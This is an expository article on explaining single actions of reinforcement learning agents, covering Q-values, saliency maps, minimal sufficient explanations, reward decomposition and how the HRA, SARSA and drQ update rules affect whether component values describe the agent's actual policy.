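# Explaining Single Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents with Learned Explanation Models

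## What does it mean to explain one action of a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It has produced strong players of Go and Atari games, and researchers have applied it to robots, traffic lights and power grids. In most current systems, the trained agent is a neural network that takes in a description of the situation and outputs a score for each available action. These scores determine which action the agent takes, but they don't show why one action scores higher than another.

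The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to fill that gap. Some of its methods learn an explanation model along with the policy, and people can use this model's outputs to account for the agent's choices. The two main ones are reward decomposition, which splits an action's value by type of reward, and action influence models, which trace an action through a causal graph to the agent's goals.

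### How the agent comes to its choice

Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function giving a number for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29.

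The Q-value of an action is the discounted total reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}\,r_{t+i}\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a\Big]$$

where $r_{t+i}$ is the reward that arrives $i$ steps after the present step $t$.

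A delivery robot at a fork in a corridor has a Q-value of 12 for turning left and 10 for turning right, so it turns left. For simplicity, the trip ends one step after the turn, and the reward is 20 for a delivery and −10 for a collision. The robot might have a 70% chance of delivering and a 20% chance of colliding on the left (14 − 2 = 12), and a 50% chance of delivering and no chance of colliding on the right (10 − 0 = 10). It would then be accepting a higher risk of collision for a better chance of delivery. Alternatively, the chance of delivery might be 60% on both sides, with a 20% risk of collision only on the right. The Q-values would still be 12 and 10, but the robot would be turning left because left is safer. Anyone deciding whether to use this robot in a hospital would want to know which explanation is true, but they couldn't tell from the Q-values, which are the same in both cases.

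Agents learn their Q-values in different ways. Q-learning keeps an estimate for each state and action, and after every step it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of the *best* action in the next state:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here α sets the size of each update and $s'$ is the next state. Because of the maximum, the estimates approach the values of the best policy even while the agent tries random actions.

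SARSA (short for state, action, reward, state, action) replaces the maximum in Q-learning's update with the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next. It therefore learns the value of the policy the agent follows while exploring, including its random actions. Next to a cliff edge, where a random step can be fatal, the two rules can give quite different Q-values for the same action.

A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table of estimates with a neural network that takes in the state and outputs the Q-values of all actions at once. It trains on stored past steps, with targets computed by an older copy of the network, and then picks the action with the highest Q-value.

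An actor-critic agent learns two functions. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates values that are used to train the actor. After training, the actor selects actions without using the critic. An explanation of the critic's values is therefore only indirectly about the agent's choice, unlike an explanation of a DQN's Q-values, which directly determine its action.

### What a person might be asking

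Methods for explaining machine learning were mostly developed for classifiers, which label each input separately. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) argue in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* that agents are different because an agent's current state results from the action it took in the previous state, and the reward for an action may come only many steps later. An explanation of an action can therefore cover its consequences as well as the input.

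A local explanation covers one decision in one state, while a global explanation describes how the agent behaves across states. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), the newest large survey of the field, counts 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain single actions and 13 that explain a particular sequence of actions. These categories can overlap, since the survey classes decision-tree policies as explaining the whole policy, though anyone can also read a single decision off the tree.

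Questions about a single action also come in a plain and a contrastive form. "Why did the robot turn left?" has many true answers, including that the corridor forked. "Why did it turn left rather than right?" limits the answers to reasons for choosing left over right. Dazeley and colleagues, following earlier work by Miller, consider contrastive explanation a key part of how people explain things to each other. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, add a reason from the psychology of explanation: people often ask for an explanation when what they see differs from what they expected, and what they expected becomes the alternative.

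One way to answer a contrastive question is to change the state until the agent would have turned right, then show the person the changed state. Another is to keep the state fixed and compare what the two actions lead to, as reward decomposition and action influence models do.

Explanation methods also differ in when the explanation is created. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) defines a post hoc method as one that creates an additional model to explain an existing one, and intrinsic interpretability as building a model that people can understand directly, such as a small decision tree. Explanation models that learn alongside the policy fit neither description well. In reward decomposition, for example, the designer splits the reward before training begins, so the explanation is not added afterward, but the policy can still be a neural network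 that people cannot understand directly.

### Faithful and useful

Faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, is the degree to which an explanation reports what determined the agent's choice. Rationalisation is the obvious way for an explanation to be unfaithful. In their survey, Milani and colleagues describe two systems, from 2018 and 2019, that learned to explain actions from explanations supplied by people. Such a system can produce a fluent reason with no connection to the agent's computation, and they warn that any trust it earns is unfounded. If the robot at the fork in fact went left to make more deliveries at the risk of more collisions, "left is safer" would reassure its owner but be false.

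Researchers commonly test whether an explanation is faithful by removing the features or time steps it marks as critical and measuring how far the agent's performance falls. They then remove the ones it marks as unimportant, which should make little difference (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*). This test can establish that a feature or time step mattered, but it is much weaker at establishing why, since an explanation that gives the wrong reason for the right feature would still pass.

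An explanation's usefulness to a person is separate from its faithfulness. A printout of every weight in the network is perfectly faithful but helps nobody, and a false reason may be easy to follow. Measuring usefulness takes experiments with people, which are not common. Saulières found that 55 of 238 papers in the field included a user study of the proposed method.

### Saliency maps

The saliency map is the explanation that later studies most often compare with their own. It applies when the state is an image, such as a frame of an Atari game, and overlays a heat map on that image to mark the regions that mattered most to the agent's decision. Some methods compute the map from the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and others take it from an attention mechanism inside the network. Perturbation methods change the image and measure the effect. In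 2018, Greydanus and colleagues blurred the image around one small patch at a time and recorded how much the agent's policy changed. A large change meant that the patch was salient.

A saliency map shows which parts of the input affected the output, but the viewer has to work out why. If the robot's map highlights a person standing in the right-hand corridor, the person evidently affected the output, but the map does not show whether the robot expects a collision or a blocked delivery. Milani and colleagues report the view that saliency is insufficient for explaining reinforcement learning because the conclusions people draw from it are highly subjective. They found that most claims in the papers they surveyed were stories made up either after looking at a map or beforehand and then checked against one.

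### Explaining planned decisions

Before deep networks became dominant, researchers worked on explaining MDP policies computed by planning. In planning, a designer specifies the transition and reward functions and a solver computes the best policy from them, so everything an explanation might use is known exactly. Two methods from 2008 and 2009 already contain much of what later methods use.

In *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008) present work on an assistant to train power-plant operators. "Factored" means that each state is described by the values of several variables, here quantities such as drum pressure and feed-water flow. The researchers noticed that a human expert's written explanations for the trainees always started from the most important variable in the situation, so they proposed two rules for finding that variable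 automatically. The utility rule changes one variable at a time, holds the others fixed, and picks the variable that makes the largest difference to the expected total reward. The policy rule instead counts how often such a change would alter the optimal action.

For 30 plant states, the researchers reported strong agreement between the chosen variables and the expert's, and they preferred the utility rule because its results were more specific. In a companion paper, *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues used the policy rule only to break ties and matched the expert in all 10 cases. They also reported an experiment in which trainees who received explanations did better than trainees who did not. It provides little evidence about the automatic explanations because it had only 10 participants and used the expert's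 own explanations.

Even when it agrees with an expert, the utility rule can give a high score to a variable that greatly affects how well the agent is doing but not which action it should take. If a low battery lowers the Q-values of both the robot's actions by 5, to 7 and 5, left is still the better action, yet the battery scores high under the utility rule. The policy rule would correctly ignore it. Nashed and colleagues also object that a 2009 version of the method may compare altered states that the system could never reach from its current one.

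Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, looked at outcomes instead. Their method computes an occupancy frequency λ for each rewarded outcome, which is the expected number of times that the agent will reach it, discounted where the problem calls for that. Multiply each frequency by its reward $r$, add up the products, and the sum is the value of the recommended action. An explanation is a selection of these products. It is *sufficient* if the selection is enough to prove the action better than every alternative, even when everything left out counts at the worst possible reward:

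$$V_{\text{MSE}}=\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i r_i+\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i r_i^{\min}\;>\;Q^{\pi^*}(s_0,a)\quad\text{for every other action }a$$

Here $s_0$ is the present state, $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $k$ is the number of products in the selection. A selection is *minimal* if no smaller one satisfies the inequality. The program ranks the products by how much the sum would fall without each one, adds them one at a time until the inequality holds, and puts each added product into a sentence template.

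In the robot's first story, turning left leads to a delivery with frequency 0.7, which is worth 14. If the explanation includes only that fact, the worst case is a certain collision, worth −10, and the total of 14 − 10 = 4 does not beat the 10 for turning right. If it also includes the fact that left avoids a collision with frequency 0.8, only the remaining 0.2 counts at −10, so the total is 14 − 2 = 12 and the proof is complete. The explanation would be that left is likely to lead to a delivery about 0.7 times and to no collision about 0.8 times. This is correct, but a reader will probably take the avoided collisions as a point in favour of left, even though right avoids collisions every time.

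Khan and colleagues tried the method on an MDP that advises students on courses and on one that prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands. The explanations were short. Of the 182 advising states, 134 needed only one product, and none of the 382 handwashing states needed more than 6 of the 19 possible products. As one would expect, explanations needed more products when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

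The researchers then showed each of 37 computer science students three computed advising explanations. In 59% of cases the students said they understood the explanation without further information, and in 71% they said it had helped them decide. They had at first disagreed with 26 of the 111 recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds in 9 of those cases. Most found the human advisers' explanations easier to understand than the computed ones. The study collected the students' opinions but did not test whether they could now predict what the system would recommend.

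The students kept asking, "Why is action a better than action b?" Khan and colleagues extended the system to fill in the same templates for the student's preferred option. For the robot, this gives 0.7 deliveries against 0.5 and 0.8 avoided collisions against 1.0, which makes the trade-off visible.

### Where learned explanation models fit

Surveys of the field classify its methods differently. Milani and colleagues group methods by whether they explain which features affected an action, which aspects of training or the MDP led to the behaviour, or how the agent behaves over the long term. The second group includes reward decomposition and action influence models. Qing and colleagues object that these groups overlap, and instead classify methods by which part of the problem they explain (agent model, reward, state or task). Cheng and colleagues distinguish explanations that identify input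 features, critical time steps or influential training data from self-explaining policies.

Saulières's scheme is the most helpful for single actions because it separates the importance of features in the current state from the outcomes the agent expects. Saliency maps and relevant variables fall under feature importance, while minimal sufficient explanations fall under expected outcomes. Learned explanation models also concern expected outcomes, but they lack the exact transition and reward functions that a planner starts with, so they must learn those outcomes from the agent's experience.

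Such a model can split the reward expected from a choice by type, so that the robot's 12 becomes 14 for deliveries and −2 for collisions. Of the ten works that Saulières lists as explaining an action by its rewards, eight use this method, called reward decomposition. The model can also describe the action's causal effects. For example, turning left puts the robot in a particular corridor, which changes its chance of reaching the ward, and reaching the ward earns the reward. Five works in the survey explain actions with causal models, and three of those use action influence models.

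## How does reward decomposition explain why one action was preferred to another?

### Why component Q-values add up

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent receives a single number as its reward after each step. If the delivery robot completes a delivery and bumps into someone in the same step, it receives 20 − 10 = 10, and the number 10 carries no trace of the two events behind it. In reward decomposition, the designer names the types of reward beforehand and the environment returns one number for each type. The same step then yields a list, with 20 for deliveries and −10 for collisions. The agent still tries to maximise the total. If $C$ is the set of types and $R_c$ is the reward of type $c$, then

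$$R(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}R_c(s,a)$$

Each type has its own Q-value. The component Q-value $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted total of type-$c$ reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy π afterwards. For any fixed policy, the component Q-values of an action add up exactly to its ordinary Q-value. The proof is short, and van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, write it out for a policy that picks its actions at random. It works in the same way for every other fixed policy:

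$$\begin{aligned}Q^{\pi}(s,a)&=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}\sum_{c\in C}R_c(s_{t+i},a_{t+i})\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a\Big]\\&=\sum_{c\in C}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}R_c(s_{t+i},a_{t+i})\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a\Big]=\sum_{c\in C}Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the definition of the Q-value, with the reward written as a sum over reward types. The second line swaps the order of the two sums and uses the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. That property holds even when the types affect each other, for example when a collision makes a delivery late.

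The proof requires every component to use the same policy and discount factor. If each component Q-value were instead computed for the policy that is best for that type of reward alone, the sum could be higher than any single policy can achieve, and some learning rules have this flaw.

### From faster learning to explanation

Researchers first split rewards to help agents learn. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed building an agent out of several subagents. Each subagent learns from its own reward function and sends its Q-value for each action to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the largest total Q-value. In some tasks, each subagent can ignore much of the state, which makes its learning problem smaller.

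Van Seijen and colleagues used a similar design with deep networks. In one of their tasks, an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid to collect five fruits, which appear at random in five of ten possible places. Each place has its own component, whose value depends only on the agent's position and whether that place holds a fruit. The resulting agent clearly outperformed a DQN with the same network, and another version played the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man at an above-human level.

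Van Seijen and colleagues point out that a reward function can be split in infinitely many ways. They recommend components that each depend on only a few state variables, because those are easy to learn. Components chosen this way need not mean anything to a person.

In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (2018), Erwig, Fern and colleagues divided the reward into meaningful types and used these to explain what adaptive programs had learned to do. In an adaptive program, a programmer who is unsure how to code a decision leaves it open for reinforcement learning to fill in. The programmer also adds short annotations that name the types of reward. For their example game, the researchers split the total reward into a reward for each fruit and a penalty for lightning, and trained a separate Q-function for each type.

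A year later, several of the same researchers extended the method to reinforcement learning agents in general. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues note that many environments compute the reward from meaningful parts but give the agent only the total. For example, the reward for an agent that plays the video game Dota 2 is a sum of more than ten types, including kills, deaths and net worth.

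### Comparing two actions

To explain why an agent prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$ in state $s$, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the component Q-values of one from those of the other. The result is the reward difference explanation (RDX), which has one entry for each type of reward:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive entry is a reason for $a_1$ and a negative entry is a reason for $a_2$. The entries are usually shown in a bar chart with one bar per reward type. Since the components add up to the Q-value, the bars add up to the gap between the two Q-values, so the chart accounts for the whole preference.

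For the robot at the fork, the RDX separates the two stories that the Q-values could not:

| | Left | Right | RDX (left − right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First story:** deliveries | 14 | 10 | +4 |
| collisions | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| total | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| **Second story:** deliveries | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| collisions | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| total | 12 | 10 | +2 |

The bars show the trade-off in the first story, while in the second the deliveries cancel out and only the collisions count.

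Reporting only the largest component of the chosen action can give the wrong reason for the preference. In the second story, deliveries are by far the largest component of turning left, but they are just as large for turning right, so they cannot explain why the agent preferred one to the other.

### The minimal sufficient explanation

An RDX with a dozen bars may be hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which picks out the bars that matter most. Its positive half, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Its negative half, MSX⁻, is the smallest set of disadvantages that shows why MSX⁺ could not be any smaller.

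The first step is to add up the sizes of all the negative differences. This total is the disadvantage $d$ of the preferred action:

$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|$$

The positive half is then

$$\text{MSX}^{+}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

where $|M|$ is the number of reward types in the set $M$. For the negative half, take the sum of the positive half and leave out its smallest member. What remains is the "just-insufficient advantage" $v$, so named because it is no longer enough to outweigh $d$:

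$$v=\sum_{c\in\text{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c-\min_{c\in\text{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c$$

$$\text{MSX}^{-}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{c\in M}-\Delta_c>v$$

Suppose a more elaborate delivery robot has six types of reward. For turning left rather than right, the differences are +9 for deliveries, +5 for punctuality, +1 for quietness, −8 for collisions, −2 for battery use and −1 for wear. They add up to +4, so the robot turns left. The disadvantage is 8 + 2 + 1 = 11.

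A greedy procedure finds the positive half by adding the advantages one at a time, from largest to smallest, until the sum exceeds 11. The first advantage, 9, is not enough, but adding 5 gives 14, so the positive half is {+9, +5}. The procedure always finds a smallest set because, for any k, no k advantages have a larger sum than the k largest.

Removing the smallest member, 5, from the positive half leaves a total of 9, called the just-insufficient advantage. The same procedure then adds up the disadvantages, starting with the largest, until their total exceeds 9. The largest, 8, is not enough, but 8 + 2 = 10 is, so the negative half is {−8, −2}. The robot turns left because of deliveries and punctuality, which are both needed to outweigh the extra collisions and battery use.

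The MSX omits the two bars of size 1. The remaining four add up to 14 − 10 = 4, which equals the true gap between the Q-values only because the omitted +1 and −1 cancel. In general, the MSX shows which advantages are enough to settle the preference, but not how large the preference is. If several sets tie for smallest, Juozapaitis and colleagues choose the one with the largest sum and break any remaining tie by a fixed ordering of the reward types.

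If the preferred action is at least as good on every type of reward, as in the robot's second story, it has no disadvantage to outweigh. Juozapaitis and colleagues treat both halves of the MSX as empty in this case. (Read strictly, their formula would still require one advantage, since an empty set sums to 0 and 0 is not greater than 0.) An empty MSX therefore represents the clearest preference an agent can have. Someone looking at a blank chart could easily conclude that the agent had no reason for its choice, so it would be wise to explain this case in words.

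At the other extreme, the MSX contains every bar and is no shorter than the RDX. If the differences are +3, +3, +3, −4 and −4, the disadvantages total 8, and only all three advantages together exceed that. Any two advantages total 6, and only both disadvantages together exceed that.

This tends to happen when two actions are close in value. The MSX can omit the smallest advantage only if the remaining advantages still exceed the disadvantage, so the gap between the Q-values must be larger than the smallest advantage. For the robot with six types of reward, the gap is 4 and the smallest advantage is 1, so the MSX can omit that advantage. With the five differences above, the gap is 1 and the smallest advantage is 3, so the MSX must include it. The same was true of Khan and colleagues' minimal sufficient explanations.

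The two kinds of explanation differ in how they treat whatever they leave out. Khan and colleagues assume that it takes the worst possible value. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the values that the agent actually estimated, reasoning that its preference depends on them. Juozapaitis and colleagues' explanations are therefore shorter and, unlike Khan and colleagues', also show the disadvantages of the preferred action.

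### Shaping rewards in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues built an interface for specialists to inspect an agent. The user loads a trained agent and a recorded run, steps through the run, and picks any two actions to see their component Q-values, RDX and MSX.

The researchers tested reward decomposition on Lunar Lander, a standard task in which a small rocket has to land on a pad. At each step, the agent fires the main engine, the left engine or the right engine, or does nothing. It earns 100 points for a safe landing, loses 100 for a crash, and loses points for fuel when it fires the main engine or a side engine. The agent receives the points for landing or crashing only at the end, so the task also includes shaping rewards, which guide the agent while it learns. The researchers split these into four types, for the rocket's angle, its speed, its distance from the pad and the contact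 of its legs with the ground. Together with the rewards for landing, crashing and the two kinds of engine use, this made eight types.

Two of their training methods produced agents that consistently landed safely. The researchers looked at a state near the landing pad, where they thought the choice between firing the main engine and doing nothing should depend mostly on avoiding a crash. Instead, the shaping rewards for speed and distance from the pad dominated the MSX, and the rewards for landing and crashing had hardly any influence. The researchers describe the same pattern at other decision points and conclude that shaping rewards almost entirely governed the agents' policies.

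This would worry a designer, who adds shaping rewards only to get the rocket to land. An agent that mostly pursues them will do well as long as they lead to safe landings, but it may do badly when they don't. The designer couldn't foresee this from the agent's score or its total Q-values.

Some shaping rewards are harmless, however. Van Seijen and colleagues mention that a shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it is "potential-based". Such a reward gives every state a score Φ and pays the agent γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. When these payments are discounted and added up over a whole run, everything between the first state and the last cancels:

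$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{i}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\big)=\gamma^{n}\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a score of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends on the present state but not on the action. All actions then have the same component Q-value for this reward, so its bar in the RDX is zero. The shaping bars near the landing pad were large, so those shaping rewards were not harmless in this sense unless the learned values were badly wrong.

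The small bars for landing and crashing are harder to interpret because a Q-value assumes that the agent follows its policy after the current action. If a competent agent does nothing for one step, it can usually still fire the engine on the next, so a crash is about equally unlikely either way. The crash reward would then cancel out of the RDX even for an agent that would give up a lot of other reward to avoid crashing. The case study is good evidence that the shaping rewards decided between individual actions, but weaker evidence about what the policy as a whole would do without them. The researchers could have tested this by removing the shaping rewards and training further.

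### A robot arm and a wireless network

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, applied the method to a simulated robot arm with a suction cup. Cubes and bowls in the colours of the rainbow sit on a table. The arm should pick up only the cubes, in order of colour from purple to red. The shape reward is 1 for picking up a cube and 0 for a bowl. The colour reward ranges from 0 to 1 and is highest for purple.

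The agent works from an overhead image of the table, and each action is a pixel at which to pick. One neural network estimates the colour component for every pixel, and another estimates the shape component. The arm then goes to the pixel where the two estimates have the largest sum.

The researchers made each action a complete pick because small movements are hard to explain. If several objects lie to the left of the gripper, an explanation of "move left" does not show which object the arm is heading for.

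In one scene, they compared the selected pixel with pixel A, which had the highest colour value, and pixel B, which had the highest shape value:

| Pixel | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected (blue cube) | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| A (blue cube) | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| B (red cube) | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

Compared with B, the selected pixel is much better on colour (+0.540) and worse on shape (−0.229). Compared with A, it is slightly worse on colour (−0.020) and better on shape (+0.090). The arm therefore preferred this pixel to B because of colour and to A because of shape, so the explanation depends on which alternative the pixel is compared with.

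Lu and colleagues also gave the numbers to ChatGPT so that users could ask questions about them. It correctly answered that the selected pixel was preferable to B because its better colour made up for its worse shape. But two of the differences in the printed prompt are wrong. The shape difference from A appears as −0.09, which would make the selected pixel worse than A in both respects, even though the arm preferred it. Readers can catch such errors by checking that the differences add up to the gap between the totals, which is 0.070 here.

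Splitting the reward did not make the arm perform worse. Over ten runs, the arm made the best possible pick about 91% of the time with the split reward, compared with about 88% for ordinary Q-learning on the summed reward. The researchers also trained a simulated drone to choose landing spots, with one reward for flat ground and another for coloured surfaces. They gave example explanations for both tasks but did not test whether these helped anyone understand the agents.

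Engineers can also use reward decomposition to improve the reward itself. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*, Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues (2024) trained teams of agents to adjust how a wireless network encodes virtual- and augmented-reality traffic. Their original reward combined the share of data packets delivered, the delay and the data rate. After splitting it, they found in simulations that the packet-delivery reward contributed most to good performance.

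They then used the components to guide the agents' choice of actions. Compared with an existing method that adjusts packet size, their best algorithm improved packet loss by up to 67.9%, jitter (the variation in delay) by up to 41.4% and delay by up to 33.3%. These gains do not show how much the decomposition itself helped, because the existing method is a different algorithm and the researchers also changed the structure of the networks and the training objective.

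Two newer works build on the same additive identity. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits each component Q-value by time step, to show when the agent expects to collect each type of reward. For example, two routes might have the same collision component even though the risk comes immediately on one and much later on the other. The method requires the total reward to be a linear function of its components, such as a weighted sum, so it could not split a reward that multiplied speed by safety.

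*TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to decompose the reward. It gives the model the code of a controller's reward function and a description of the system, and prompts it to rewrite the code to return a separate, named reward for each control objective. This saves the designer some work, but the quality of the explanation then depends on how well the language model splits the reward.

### What the method leaves out

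An RDX shows which type of reward favoured an action, but not which features of the state produced that advantage. If the robot's RDX has a bar of +4 for deliveries, the agent estimated that turning left would lead to more deliveries. That estimate might depend on an empty corridor, a nearby lift, or a pattern of light on the floor that happened to coincide with successful deliveries during training. A saliency map marks such features but doesn't show which rewards they affect.

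This may be one reason why researchers rarely use reward decomposition alone. Six of the eight works that Saulières lists under the method combine it with something else. Iucci and colleagues, for example, study a robot that works alongside a person. They compare two of the robot's possible speeds on four types of reward, and add a separate explanation of its policy.

The method also does not explain how the agent arrived at its estimates. In Lu and colleagues' scene, picking up any cube earns the same shape reward, but the network gave the selected red cube a shape value of 0.745 and the blue cube at pixel B only 0.516. The blue cube may have been harder to grip at that pixel, or the network may have been worse at recognising blue cubes. The RDX cannot show which is true, because each component Q-value comes from a neural network that is no easier to understand than the single network it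 replaces.

When an agent chooses the action with the largest sum of component Q-values, its RDX always correctly shows which components favoured that action. Users will usually also read the bars as predictions of the rewards the agent will go on to collect. Those predictions are accurate only if the learned component Q-values match the policy the agent follows.

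## When do the learned components describe the policy the agent follows?

Every update to a component Q-value depends on an assumed next action. If the agent would take a different action, the component describes a policy that the agent does not follow.

### Three update rules

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three learning rules that differ only in this assumption. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives a reward $r_c$ of each type and arrives in state $s'$. All three rules then update each component in the same way:

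$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\big(r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')-Q_c(s,a)\big)$$

They choose the next action $a'$ differently:

| Rule | Next action $a'$ in the update | Policy the components describe |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward architecture (HRA) | $\arg\max_{a}Q_c(s',a)$, separately for each type | a different policy for each type |
| Decomposed SARSA | the action the agent actually takes next | the policy followed while exploring |
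| Decomposed Q-learning (drQ) | $\arg\max_{a}\sum_{c}Q_c(s',a)$ | the policy with the highest total |

HRA, which van Seijen and colleagues used for Ms. Pac-Man, runs ordinary Q-learning on each component as if that type of reward were the only one. Decomposed SARSA comes from Russell and Zimdars. The agent usually explores by an "ε-greedy" rule, taking a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest total.

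Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted drQ from a 2004 method for teams of cooperating agents, replacing the agents with reward types. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues had already proposed the same rule in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They called it "empathic" planning and wanted better policies rather than explanations.

### A robot that waits for ever

An example adapted from Laroche and colleagues shows how much the choice of next action matters. The delivery robot is at a fork, where it can drive to the ward or the charging dock, or wait. Reaching the ward gives a delivery reward of 10, and reaching the dock gives a charging reward of 10. Either one ends the trip. Waiting gives no reward and leaves the robot where it is. The discount factor is 0.9.

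HRA computes the delivery component's value as if the robot will go to the ward after waiting, so waiting gets a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. It computes the charging component's value as if the robot will go to the dock, so waiting gets 9 there too. The total for waiting is 18, while the total for leaving is only 10, so the robot waits. The values are the same at the next step, so it never leaves.

drQ uses the same next action for both components. The best total after waiting is 10, so waiting is worth 9 and the robot leaves. In the table below, the robot goes to the ward when the two exits tie, and the SARSA values are for an agent that explores with ε = 0.1.

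| Rule | Component | Ward | Dock | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | deliveries | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| | charging | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| | **total** | 10 | 10 | **18** |
| Decomposed SARSA | deliveries | 10 | 0 | 8.66 |
| | charging | 0 | 10 | 0.31 |
| | **total** | 10 | 10 | **8.97** |
| drQ | deliveries | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| | charging | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| | **total** | 10 | 10 | **9** |

The HRA robot's RDX for waiting instead of going to the ward is −1 for deliveries and +9 for charging. The robot waits because of these values, so the RDX is faithful to the choice. However, it is false as a prediction because this robot will never charge.

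The error always goes in the same direction, because adding up separate maxima can never give less than the maximum of the sum:

$$\sum_{c}\max_{a'}Q_c(s',a')\;\ge\;\max_{a'}\sum_{c}Q_c(s',a')$$

Laroche and colleagues show that HRA's rule therefore overestimates the value of states where the components disagree about the best action. They call a state an "attractor" when the overestimate is so large that the agent prefers staying put to pursuing any goal. At the fork, this happens whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. Random tie-breaking does not help, because the agent strictly prefers waiting.

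An attractor can exist without exits that end the episode. Suppose an agent on a grid has a wall to the south and a fruit two steps away in each other direction. A step towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. At a discount factor of 0.9, HRA assigns a value of 2.43 to bumping into the wall and 2.36 to moving towards a fruit, so the agent bumps into the wall indefinitely.

Laroche and colleagues observed this in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with 75 possible fruit positions and two ghosts. With HRA's rule and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 fixed this and gave near-optimal play, but it also made the agent short-sighted. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the drQ rule with a discount factor of 0.9 did better than HRA's rule, even with noise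 of 100 times the variance.

Van Seijen and colleagues knew that HRA's total generally differs from the optimal Q-value, and accepted this in exchange for faster learning. They also tried a version in which every component is learned as if the agent's future actions were uniformly random, and it did best of the HRA versions on their fruit-collecting task. Its components add up exactly to the Q-value of a random policy, which the trained agent does not follow. Checking that the bars add up therefore doesn't show that they describe the agent.

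### What the drQ theorem guarantees

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, for every state, action and reward type, drQ's $Q_c(s,a)$ converges with probability 1 to the component Q-value of the optimal policy. They assume the standard conditions for Q-learning. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes α must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. A step size of $1/n$ at the $n$-th update of a state and action meets both step-size conditions.

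Adding up the drQ updates over all reward types gives the ordinary Q-learning update, so existing proofs apply to the total. Laroche and colleagues' theorem about the same rule covers only this total, but an explanation also needs the individual components to be correct.

The usual proof that Q-learning converges depends on the update being a contraction. Applying the expected update to two different tables of Q-values shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates make every table converge to the same values.

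The drQ components lack this property. Suppose the ward has value 10.01 and the dock 10 in one table, and these values are swapped in another. The tables differ by only 0.01. Under the first, the robot goes to the ward after waiting, so waiting gets a delivery value of about 9, but under the second it goes to the dock, so waiting gets a delivery value of 0. A single update thus turns a difference of 0.01 into one of about 9. The total does not jump, because it is about 9 whichever exit the robot takes.

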